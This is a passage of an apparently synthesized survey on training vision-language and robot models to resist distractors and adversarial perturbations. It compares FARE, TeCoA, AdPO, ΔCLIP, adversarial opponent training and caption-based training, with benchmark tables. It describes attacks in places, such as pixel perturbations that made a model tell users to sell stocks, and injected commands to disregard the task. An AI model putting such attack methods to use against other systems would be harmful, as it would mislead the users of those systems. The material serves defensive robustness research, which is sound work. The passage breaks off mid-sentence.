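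Training also raised the model's score by 15 to 17 points when the prompt named the relevant image, whether there was one distractor or five. Under the ordinary prompt, the gain grew from 6.8 points with one distractor to 15.7 with five. The nearly constant gain under the naming prompt suggests that training also reduced the harm caused by that prompt itself.

### Robots in altered scenes

Distracting inputs can harm vision-language-action models, which control robots, more than VLMs that answer a single question, because an early mistake can affect the robot's later actions.

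In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a set of simulated tasks, such as putting groceries in a basket, in seven ways. They then collected over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes by replaying recorded movements and keeping those that still worked. After a model called OpenVLA-OFT was trained on these runs, its success rate on 10,030 test tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

| Perturbation family | Before | After | In the training data |
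|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Sensor noise, blur and fog | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Added objects only |
| Robot's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Background textures | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |

About half of the overall gain comes from camera perturbations, where training and test views differed by only 5 degrees. The large improvement therefore shows only that the model learned to work from views close to those in training. The robot's starting position is the only type of perturbation left out of training entirely. The model improved there by 8.6 points but still failed on seven tasks in ten. Fei and colleagues did not train a copy of the model for equally long on unaltered scenes, so it is unclear whether this small gain came from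 the other perturbations or from more training.

The object layout row comes closest to measuring distraction, but its score combines results from scenes with added, irrelevant objects and scenes in which the target object has moved. Before this training, several models handled added objects fairly well and moved targets badly, so we can't tell from the 77.6% how much better the trained model is at ignoring added objects.

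High scores on reworded instructions need similar caution, because a model that ignores its instructions is hard to distract with extra words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the untreated OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed what the instruction asked for, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because models tended to carry out the original task.

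### Text first, then pictures, then clean examples

Xie and colleagues trained three robot models, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, with perturbed text and images. Their STRONG-VLA benchmark has 12 kinds of text perturbation and 16 kinds of visual perturbation. The text perturbations include gibberish, odd symbols, descriptions of irrelevant objects, and commands to disregard the task. These commands are fixed sentences that were not chosen by searching for ones that make the model fail, although Xie and colleagues call them adversarial.

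Training starts with perturbed instructions, then uses perturbed pictures, and ends with a shorter stage on clean examples at a tenth of the learning rate. Xie and colleagues argue that mixing all of these gives the model conflicting goals, because clean inputs train it to attend to fine detail and perturbed inputs train it to ignore fine detail. They test this in a comparison on OpenVLA. "Held out" refers to families they left out of training.

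| Training of OpenVLA | Text, trained families | Text, held out | Pictures, trained families | Pictures, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and perturbed examples mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Text, then pictures | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Text, then pictures, then clean | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

The full sequence did best, but it beat mixing by only 0.1 to 3.1 points. Most of the improvement on text came simply from training on perturbed examples. Without the final clean stage, the model did worse on perturbed images than a model with no robustness training. On clean inputs, the full training lowered success by a point or less for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT and raised it by 2.75 points for π0.

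Among the held-out families, irrelevant descriptions are the closest to distracting inputs. Training raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 2.3% to 63.5%, and π0's from 3.0% to 23.3%, when a description of unrelated objects preceded the instruction. These are large gains on sentences unlike any in training, although both models still did far worse than on clean instructions, where they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Because the training perturbations also put extra material before or after the instruction, the models may have learned to find the command within a longer text. That would help much less with other distractions, such as a misleading label in the picture.

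The held-out visual family consists of noise that changes from frame to frame. Robustness training changed the three models' average success rates under this noise by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, which Xie and colleagues see as a failure to generalize. But the noise did almost no harm even before training. OpenVLA succeeded 68.6% of the time with it and 70.3% without it, so training had little to recover.

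Xie and colleagues compared their method, STRONG-VLA, with RobustVLA, which trains with heavier noise. Under heavy Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded 0.8% of the time with no robustness training, 1.0% after STRONG-VLA training and 60.9% after RobustVLA training. Although STRONG-VLA training included Gaussian noise, it gave almost no protection against noise this strong.

Xie and colleagues also tried OpenVLA-OFT on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each task in each condition.

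| Condition | Cube onto plate, before | After | Carrot into bowl, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Distracting command first | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish at the end | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Altered colors | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Rotated image | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Noise varying by frame | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Under perturbation, successes rose from 13 to 21 out of 50 with the cube and from 18 to 45 out of 50 with the carrot. Training made the added text harmless in the carrot task, but the same text still caused eight failures in ten attempts in the cube task. Ten attempts are too few to judge the smaller differences, including the drop from 8 to 6 successes with clean inputs. The real-robot test did not include descriptions of irrelevant objects, so the large gain on that type of perturbation was shown only in simulation.

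### Why these trials cannot rank heuristic and adversarial training

None of these five trials isolates the effect of heuristic training on distraction, because that requires both a control model given the same training on unaltered examples and a test with distractors. The two mathematics trials have the control but test only on ordinary questions. The other three, by Huynh et al., Fei et al. and Xie et al., test on perturbed inputs but lack the control.

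Still, extra training is unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as OpenVLA-OFT's rise from 2.3% to 63.5%. Training on heuristic perturbations can therefore greatly reduce the harm from similar perturbations, but the evidence that it helps with less similar ones is much weaker.

These gains also cannot be compared with gains from separate adversarial trials. The sixteen-point gain in circular accuracy and the twelve-point gain in robot success use different metrics, and the size of a gain depends on how much the perturbation initially hurt the model. It also depends on tuning. In NoisyRollout, training failed at a setting slightly stronger than the one that gave the best result, so an adversarial method could look better only because the heuristic one used the wrong strength.

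A fair comparison of heuristic and adversarial augmentation would train copies of one model on the same examples, tune both methods equally well, and test them on perturbation families that neither used. It would also give both methods the same amount of computation. Giving each method one perturbed copy per example would favor the adversarial method, because an adversarial copy made with ten PGD steps takes several times as much computation as a heuristic copy.

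## Training experiments with adversarial pixel changes

Adversarial training on images usually changes each pixel value by at most 2 to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. It makes models much more resistant to attacks of the same kind, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Much less evidence exists on visible distractors, but it suggests that pixel-level training does little against them.

In early work with VLMs, VILLA (2020) adversarially perturbed embeddings to improve ordinary accuracy. TeCoA (2022) and its successors instead perturbed pixels with PGD to protect the image encoder against attacks.

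### What TeCoA and FARE hold fixed

Many VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, take their image encoder from CLIP. A robust copy of that encoder can replace the original without retraining the language model, if its embeddings still carry the same information in the same form. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces FARE, which, like TeCoA, fine-tunes the encoder on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

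TeCoA holds the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names fixed. PGD looks for the pixel changes that most weaken the match between a photograph and its correct class name, and training adjusts the encoder to restore that match. FARE instead holds fixed the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. If φ is the encoder in training, φ₀ the original, x a picture and z an altered copy, the loss is

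maximum over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

FARE therefore needs no labels. It also rules out two changes that TeCoA allows. TeCoA can distort how pictures relate to any text that isn't an ImageNet class name, and it can change an embedding's length because it compares only directions. For example, TeCoA treats the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) as equal, but LLaVA's language model would receive numbers twice as large from the second.

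The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. The questions in VQAv2 are about photographs in general, those in TextVQA are about text in images, and those in POPE are about whether a certain object is present. A low POPE score means the model often reports absent objects or misses present ones.

| Encoder and training budget | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | POPE (F1 score) |
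|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 66.9% | 21.8% | 24.1% | 75.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 80.8 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 72.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 76.3 |

On VQAv2, FARE resists attacks about as well as TeCoA and loses less clean accuracy. Both lose a large share of the original model's ability to read text in pictures, and the larger perturbation budget makes this worse. Fine-tuning takes only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

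### Preference learning to protect clean accuracy

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui et al., 2026) uses direct preference optimization to try to avoid losing accuracy on clean pictures. A small VLM describes a clean picture and a copy altered by PGD. Training makes the first description more likely for the clean picture and the second less likely for the altered one. Making a wrong description less likely doesn't teach the model the right one, so a second loss trains it to give the clean description for the altered picture too. This loss gives more weight to words to which the model already assigns high probability. Training changes only the image encoder, so the encoder can be used in a larger VLM afterwards.

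With a training budget of 2/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.6% on clean VQAv2, 0.9 points below the original model. It scored 35.5% on TextVQA and 83.7 on POPE, also close to the original. Under attacks of 4/255, its VQAv2 accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 23.0% for FARE trained with the same budget.

The size of the gain under attack is less certain. An earlier version of AdPO (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which lacked the extra weight on likely words, scored 34.1% on VQAv2 with attacks of 2/255, slightly below FARE's 34.9%. The final version scored 52.3%.

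Accuracy under attack also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared a single run of 100 steps with a stronger attack with several stages, both limited to pixel changes of 8/255. The stronger attack lowered FARE's average accuracy over four question sets from 25.9% to 14.2%. AdPO did better than FARE under the stronger attack, but the researchers found that both models had limited resistance.

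### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes an encoder fit that dataset too closely, so they trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on pictures and captions from the web. They used PGD to alter each batch of pictures to match the wrong captions, and trained the encoder to match the altered pictures to the right captions.

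| Training stage | Picture size in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Images in the last stage had nine times as many pixels as those in the first, so most of the training used small images and short attacks.

Wang, Xie and colleagues then built three versions of LLaVA on ΔCLIP. ΔLLaVA received ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a VLM to answer questions and follow instructions about pictures. The two Δ²LLaVA models received adversarial instruction tuning, in which PGD alters the picture to make the model predict the wrong next word of the answer. One used three PGD steps at 4/255 and the other used five at 8/255.

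| Model | VQAv2, clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 | POPE (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 85.9 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA at 4/255 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 75.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE at 4/255 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 77.8 |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 84.8 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% | 84.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 83.0 |

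Most of the gain came from ΔCLIP, which roughly doubled accuracy under attack compared with TeCoA and FARE. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 added 11.3 points under the strongest attack but only 1.4 under the weaker one, and it lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. On POPE, the new models confuse absent and present objects much less often than models with TeCoA or FARE, but slightly more often than the original model.

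Adversarial training didn't improve clean accuracy. ΔLLaVA scores above the original LLaVA in the table, but ΔCLIP takes larger images (336 by 336 pixels) than the original encoder in the VQAv2 columns. In another test with the original encoder at 336 by 336, the original LLaVA scored 76.6% on clean VQAv2 and ΔLLaVA scored 75.9%.

ΔCLIP is also larger than the other encoders and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adversarial pre-training. Malik and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect by using an encoder of the same size as CLIP's that had already been adversarially trained on web pictures and captions. With this encoder and ordinary instruction tuning, LLaVA averaged 51.9% on four sets of clean questions, compared with 54.5% with the original CLIP and 48.5% with FARE. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, it averaged 25.9%,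 compared with 0% with CLIP and 14.2% with FARE. A large gain therefore doesn't require a larger encoder, although the training data still differed.

Adversarial instruction tuning harmed models that started from ordinary CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that their model "completely crashed". Malik and colleagues found that average accuracy on questions about clean pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while accuracy under the strongest attack remained at zero. When the same training started from the robust encoder, it raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.5 points.

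One likely reason is that PGD can make an ordinary encoder's output almost unrelated to the picture. The language model then learns to guess, because it has to produce the correct answer without usable evidence, much as in Li and colleagues' training on severely blurred diagrams.

### Attacking pictures and captions together

Training CLIP only on altered images does not protect it against altered text. Waseda and colleagues therefore trained it on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD) and captions with one word changed, a method they call multimodal adversarial training. They tested how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first for a photograph. They used a version of TeCoA that they had adapted for this task.

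| Training | Clean | Picture attacked | Caption attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA, adapted | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| Multimodal adversarial training | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 37.5% |

Training on altered images did not protect against altered captions. The caption attack lowered accuracy by 16.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.4 after adapted TeCoA and 22.7 after FARE. Training on both kinds of change reduced the drop to 11.5 points. The ordinary model still had the highest accuracy when only the caption changed, because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

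Varied captions helped too. In their main experiments, Waseda and colleagues used one caption per photograph and got 36.4% accuracy under the combined attack. Adding four more captions written by people raised accuracy to 45.6%, and adding captions from a VLM raised it to 40.3%. Randomly rotating, distorting and recoloring the pictures instead gave 35.6%, no better than leaving them unchanged.

Using a generator to redraw each photograph from its caption raised accuracy to 39.3% with two new versions per photograph, but adding more versions could lower accuracy. In a separate test with the same number of training pairs, varied descriptions of the same pictures did better than additional pairs with one caption each. Variety therefore helps in itself, as long as the added material is accurate and resembles real data. But all of these captions describe the picture, so the experiment doesn't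 test whether CLIP can ignore an irrelevant caption.

### Hard photographs

A model can resist pixel attacks that are larger than or different from those used in its training and still fail on unaltered pictures. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the encoders on several sets of such pictures. ImageNet-A contains photographs, many of them cluttered, that people usually recognize but an older classifier got wrong. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

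| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 59.6% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 58.4% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 54.2% |

The four robust encoders are fine-tuned copies of the first, so the comparison shows what the fine-tuning changed. Clean accuracy on ImageNet, the training dataset, fell by at most 5 points and sometimes rose, but on ImageNet-A it fell by 30 to 51 points, so testing only on ImageNet would miss most of the loss.

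The attacks used in training seem to cause much of the accuracy loss, at least on small pictures, and narrow training data alone doesn't seem to explain it. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), fine-tuning CLIP without attacks hardly changed its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes (85.1% before and 84.9% after). Fine-tuning with attacks lowered it to 64.6% with TeCoA and 74.4% with FARE. An encoder that learns to ignore tiny pixel differences may also lose fine detail, which would fit the drop in reading accuracy on TextVQA.

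ΔCLIP scored 46.1% on ImageNet-A and 63.3% on ObjectNet, better than the four fine-tuned encoders. The original CLIP scored 77.5% and 71.7% on images of the same size, but OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained on public data, scored only 46.5% and 59.9%, so the choice of training data makes a large difference on these tests. Measuring how much the adversarial training itself lowered ΔCLIP's scores would require a copy trained on the same data without attacks.

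### Misleading labels in the picture

The test closest to a semantic adversarial distractor uses misleading text in pictures. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six robust encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA, on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels, such as a cat labelled "dog". The encoders averaged 31.6% on these photographs and 34.2% on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues conclude that robust versions of CLIP often do worse than ordinary CLIP on hard natural inputs.

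This result rules out a large general benefit, but it doesn't prove that pixel training makes labels more distracting. The labels are physically part of the photographs, so there are no matching versions without them. A robust encoder might misclassify a cat labeled "dog" because of the label, or because it wouldn't have recognized the cat anyway. The losses on ImageNet-A make the second explanation plausible. Measuring a conditional flip rate on the same pictures with and without labels would distinguish the two explanations.

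Jia and colleagues mapped which picture regions influence the answer and found that text still affects robust CLIP, though its attention is less concentrated than ordinary CLIP's. SigLIP 2, a newer family of encoders trained with a different loss and different data, was the most robust overall in their tests.

Pixel attacks on a robust model can produce visible writing. Wang, Xie and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to make Δ²LLaVA tell users to sell their stocks, and the attacked pictures seemed to contain recognizable parts of that message. This may be because writing the message into the picture becomes the most effective attack once tiny patterns stop working. They suggest training on misleading text next.

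*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes PAINT, a more direct defense for CLIP that uses heuristic training on the distractor itself. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with misleading text added by a program, then blends the new weights with the original ones.

### Corruptions and irrelevant objects

The main results of *Robust CLIP*, *Double Visual Defense* and *AdPO* do not include tests with blur, fog or similar corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training can make image classifiers more robust to one corruption and less robust to another.

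Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures before giving them to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder. This restored accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robust models, while the same noise hardly affected answers about clean pictures. The similarity between the embeddings of attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The result shows how much adversarial pixel changes differ from visible distractors, since noise can break up a pattern that depends on exact pixel values, but a pasted object would still be visible through it. The defense also fails against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

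None of the training papers in this section reports a test with irrelevant objects or pictures. The nearest evidence comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who found that an encoder trained against pixel attacks hardly helped LLaVA-7B handle irrelevant pictures or hints.

FARE's training objective gives little reason to expect more. It trains an encoder to represent a picture the same way after an invisible change. If the picture contains an irrelevant television, a perfect FARE encoder would represent the television just as the original CLIP encoder does. Whether to ignore the television depends on the question, which LLaVA's CLIP encoder never receives. Huynh and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and greatly reduced distraction by training the language model.

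Adversarial instruction tuning trains the language model, so it could in principle teach the model which parts of a picture matter for a question. But its attacks alter pixels throughout the picture and add no irrelevant content, whereas Cai and colleagues perturb the embeddings of the distractor itself. Neither Malik and colleagues nor Wang, Xie and colleagues report whether their adversarially tuned models are harder to distract.

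## Training experiments with distractors chosen to defeat the model

Adversarial training can use visible changes as well as invisible pixel changes. A program searches for visible objects, sentences or kinds of perturbation that make a model fail, then trains the model on them. Researchers report gains from several such methods, but their experiments seldom separate the benefit of targeting the model's weaknesses from the benefit of extra training.

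### Inserting objects that make the model fail

*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang et al., February 2026) introduced Adversarial Opponent Training. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, learns to alter pictures so that a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers wrongly. The VLM then trains on the altered pictures.

The editor couldn't do this at first. When the question was where a bicycle was relative to a boat, it added another bicycle, which spoils the question. Bao and colleagues therefore made a set of suitable edits for it to learn from, in five steps:

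1. An image generator extends a photograph beyond its borders to add clutter. A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the new surroundings without mentioning the objects in the question.
2. The larger VLM discards pictures that look artificial, look like collages, or contain extra copies of the objects in the question.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers the question, and the program keeps only the pictures it gets right.
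4. The larger VLM proposes a misleading object and a place for it. The program rejects the proposal if the place overlaps an object in the question, or if the description names one.
5. The generator paints in the new object. The program keeps the picture only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B now answers wrongly.

Like worst-of-k selection, the last step favors faulty pictures as well as distracting ones. The name check would stop the program from adding a second "mug" but not a "cup", and the generator may not paint exactly what is described. Objects are counted before the new one is painted in, so the count can't catch either mistake. Bao and colleagues don't report having people check the finished pictures, whereas people rejected more than a third of the candidates for Distract-Bench.

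### Training the editor and the model in turn

Each of the three rounds begins by training the editor on 300 pictures. It earns a reward for each edit:

| Result of the edit | Reward |
|---|---|
| An object in the question changes too much | 0 |
| The objects stay similar, and the VLM is right at least once in two attempts | 0.2 |
| The objects stay similar, and the VLM is wrong both times | 1.0 |

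The program compares the original and edited images inside a box around each object in the question. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two patches and equals 1 if they are identical. An edit fails if any box scores below 0.3. This limit is loose because, when brightness and contrast stay the same, SSIM is roughly the correlation between the old and new pixel values, so the pattern inside a box can change a great deal and still pass.

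The check also covers only the area inside the boxes, so it would pass an image with a second bicycle elsewhere, even though the untrained editor made that mistake. The second attempt adds little protection, because the VLM answers without random sampling and should nearly always give the same answer.

The editor's first examples showed only added objects, but the editor also learned to remove or replace objects and make tiny pixel changes. The VLM therefore trains on a mixture of distractors and other alterations.

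After training the editor, the program uses it to alter pictures for the VLM. The VLM answers each question ten times with random sampling, and the program keeps the pictures for which three to seven answers are correct. This selects for medium difficulty, which matters because the VLM is trained with a method related to GRPO, and a model trained this way learns little from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time will get all eight answers in a group right about two times in three, while a model that is right half the time will get all eight right or all eight wrong less than 1% of the time. *VisPlay* (2026) also rewards difficulty, but it generates new questions rather than distractors.

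Medium difficulty can also indicate a faulty picture. If a second bicycle makes two answers defensible, the model may give each about half the time, and the filter will keep the picture.

### Gains over training on clean pictures

Bao and colleagues tested the VLM on VStar and HRBench, benchmarks with questions about details in large photographs. They also trained copies of it on clean pictures and on a fixed set of visual distractors from Liu, Chen and colleagues.

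| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.01% | 64.12% | 64.88% |
| Clean pictures | 74.79% | 71.75% | 70.62% |
| Fixed distractor data | 76.05% | 67.12% | 66.75% |
| Adversarial, one round | 75.63% | 71.38% | 69.38% |
| Adversarial, two rounds | 77.31% | 72.00% | 69.88% |
| Adversarial, three rounds | 80.25% | 72.38% | 71.50% |

Of VStar's 238 questions, the untreated model answered 169 correctly, the model trained on clean pictures 178, and the model with three adversarial rounds 191. Clean training therefore accounts for 9 of the 22 additional correct answers. On HRBench-4K, it accounts for 61 of 66, leaving a difference of 5 items out of 800. The items are not independent, because HRBench uses 200 photographs and repeats its questions with the answer options rotated (*Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs*, 2026).

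The 13-question lead over clean training on VStar could be partly luck. If exactly one of the two models was right on more than about 44 questions, a lead of 13 would be within the usual range of chance. Bao and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were, or results from repeated training runs.

The adversarially trained model's lead also appeared only after the first round. In that round, it correctly answered two more VStar questions than the clean-trained model but three fewer HRBench-4K questions. It received more training in later rounds, and it is unclear whether the clean-trained model trained for as long. The clean pictures may also have been easier, because the program chose ones for which the VLM already answered correctly. Clean pictures of moderate difficulty would have been a better control.

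The 4.2-point lead on VStar over training with fixed distractors can't be credited to the adversarial search alone. The fixed distractors come with science questions, so the two training sets differ in their pictures and questions as well as in how the distractors were chosen.

### VStar and HRBench do not measure distraction

VStar and HRBench contain cluttered photographs but no matching versions without the clutter, so their results can't be used to calculate how often an irrelevant object turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Bao and colleagues also don't report the trained model's accuracy on new pictures from the editor.

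The gains could come from better perception of small details. On VStar, the 13-question lead over clean training consisted of 7 questions about attributes such as color and material, 4 about positions, and 2 from a small set chosen because an older model, GPT-4V, got them wrong. More of the lead came from attributes than positions, even though the training pictures came from a dataset of questions about positions.

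The training and test data share the VStar name, so they might overlap. Bao and colleagues don't specify whether their samples came from VStar's training data or its test. But the test has only 76 questions about positions, and three rounds with 300 different samples each require 900, so the samples almost certainly came from the training data. The pictures are unlikely to overlap, because Wu and Xie (2023), in *V*, took the photographs for their training questions about positions from COCO and those for the main part of the test from SA-1B. The questions are of the same kind, however, which may be one reason why clean training helped so much.

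Scores on general benchmarks rose slightly, but some of the gain may come from better formatting, because the training gives a bonus for answers in the requested form. On a set of IQ puzzles in the BLINK benchmark, the VLM's accuracy rose from 0.67% to 10%. Both scores are far below what random guessing would score, so many answers probably failed for reasons other than perception.

### The hardest examples are poor training material

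Bao and colleagues repeated the second round with different rules for choosing pictures.

| Pictures used in training | VStar | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| Three to seven correct answers out of ten | 77.31% | 72.00% |
| All altered pictures | 76.47% | 70.75% |
| Easiest only | 76.47% | 71.00% |
| Hardest only | 73.11% | 69.88% |
| Three to seven correct, without the SSIM check | 77.31% | 70.75% |

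After training on the hardest pictures, the VLM answered 10 fewer VStar questions correctly and scored lower on both tests than it did after training on clean pictures. It may have produced too few correct answers to learn from. The hardest pictures may also have included more faulty ones, since selecting pictures the VLM gets wrong would tend to pick those out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

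The rule of three to seven correct answers has less support. Training with it gave only two more correct answers on VStar than training on every picture. Removing the SSIM check made no difference on VStar and led to 10 fewer correct answers out of 800 on HRBench-4K. Bao and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the editor's reward had already discouraged edits that would fail the check.

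### The same pictures help other models

The clearest support for training on these pictures comes from models that were not used to choose them. Bao and colleagues took the pictures made to fool Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained two newer Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models on them.

| Model | VStar, clean training | VStar, adversarial pictures | HRBench-4K, clean training | HRBench-4K, adversarial pictures |
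|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.31% | 81.51% | 74.75% | 77.12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.93% | 86.55% | 75.88% | 77.50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.24% | 42.44% | 46.75% | 50.75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.78% | 55.88% | 60.12% | 63.25% |

Models trained on the adversarial pictures scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points on VStar and 2.8 on HRBench-4K. The results are not independent, because the four models share training and test pictures, but gains in all four are less likely to be due to chance than a gain in one.

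The editor never received feedback on these four models' errors, so for them the adversarial pictures were a fixed dataset. A developer may therefore be able to reuse such pictures instead of running a new search for every model. Bao and colleagues didn't run the editor against each of the four models, so they didn't test whether distractors tailored to a model would help it more.

### Captions that point to the most confusable option

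Zhou and colleagues measured distraction directly, before and after fine-tuning their seven open VLMs on 2,050 questions from MoGround. Each time a picture question came up in training, it had a 50% chance of having no caption, a 25% chance of having its true caption, and a 25% chance of having a misleading one.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the misleading captions by changing only the detail in question in each true caption, so that it pointed to the most confusable wrong option. For the photograph of straw hats, the misleading caption might say that only one hat is beige. This is a weaker form of adversarial selection than Bao and colleagues use, because it does not depend on the errors of the model being trained.

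Questions about text always keep both the caption and the picture, and count double in the loss. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers to these questions close to those it gave before training. These measures discourage the model from ignoring captions.

The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact update for some of them. If W is a weight matrix in the language model's attention layers, the new one is

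W_new = W + w × Δ

The update Δ is the product of two thin matrices. When W is 4,096 by 4,096, they contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. The strength w can be changed after training, and Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5 after trying values up to 1.5. Distraction was lowest between 0.5 and 0.75 and rose again at higher values, while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by as much as 10.3 points in one model.

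The table shows how often captions flipped correct answers about pictures, averaged over the seven models. The reduction is the average of the models' individual percentage reductions.

| Test questions | Flipped before | Flipped after | Reduction (95% interval) | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 7.6% | 3.7% | 51% (35–60%) | +4.4 points |
| With human-written captions | 27.4% | 13.6% | 47% (25–58%) | +4.7 points |
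| With retrieved captions | 2.6% | 1.9% | 29% (9–38%) | +0.6 points |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 points, although the smallest model lost 1.2. Distraction also fell when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing an option, but the reductions were smaller, at 39%, 24% and 11% on the three tests.

The smaller reduction on retrieved captions suggests that only part of the protection carries over to different questions and captions. Even this test was not completely new, because Zhou and colleagues chose w using half of the retrieved set and measured the result on the other half. All three tests add captions, so they don't show whether the training helps against pasted objects or misleading signs in a picture.

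Training on captions can also make pictures more distracting. Zhou and colleagues tested two models for this effect on the retrieved set. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct text answers that a picture flipped rose by only 0.3 points. In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, it rose by 2.4 points, from 3.0%, which outweighed a drop of about 0.9 points in the share of picture answers that a caption flipped. The training recipe doesn't add misleading pictures to the text questions, though doing so might help.

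### Two caption treatments and no separate test

Zhou and colleagues don't test dropping captions separately from rewriting them. Answering questions without captions gives the model ordinary practice at reading images, so the misleading captions may have contributed little.

The accuracy figures suggest that ordinary practice did matter. On questions similar to those in training, overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The models already answered almost all the text questions correctly, so nearly all of the gain must come from picture questions. These make up about 60% of the set, so accuracy on them must have risen by about 7 points. Fewer flips explain only about 3 of those points, and most of the rest must come from questions the models previously couldn't answer from the picture. More accurate models tend to be less distractible, so this improvement may have caused some of the fall in distraction.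 Training one copy without captions, one with true captions and one with misleading captions would show what each contributes.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair distracted answers without training. They ran two of the models without the caption, then copied part of the internal state into the run with the caption. This removed 75% to 100% of the distraction when they applied it only to answers they knew were distracted. When they used a detector to find those answers, the repair removed only 2% to 22%. Applying the repair to every question lowered accuracy on text questions by 27 to 70 points, because it erased captions that the model needed. The trained update needs no detector or second run.

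### Picking the most harmful kind of perturbation

A program can also choose among kinds of perturbation instead of searching for a specific distractor. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the robot model π0. It tries one kind of perturbation per training step and uses past results to pick the next, whereas worst-of-k selection tries several altered copies of each example.

The method treats this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each kind of perturbation i gets a score:

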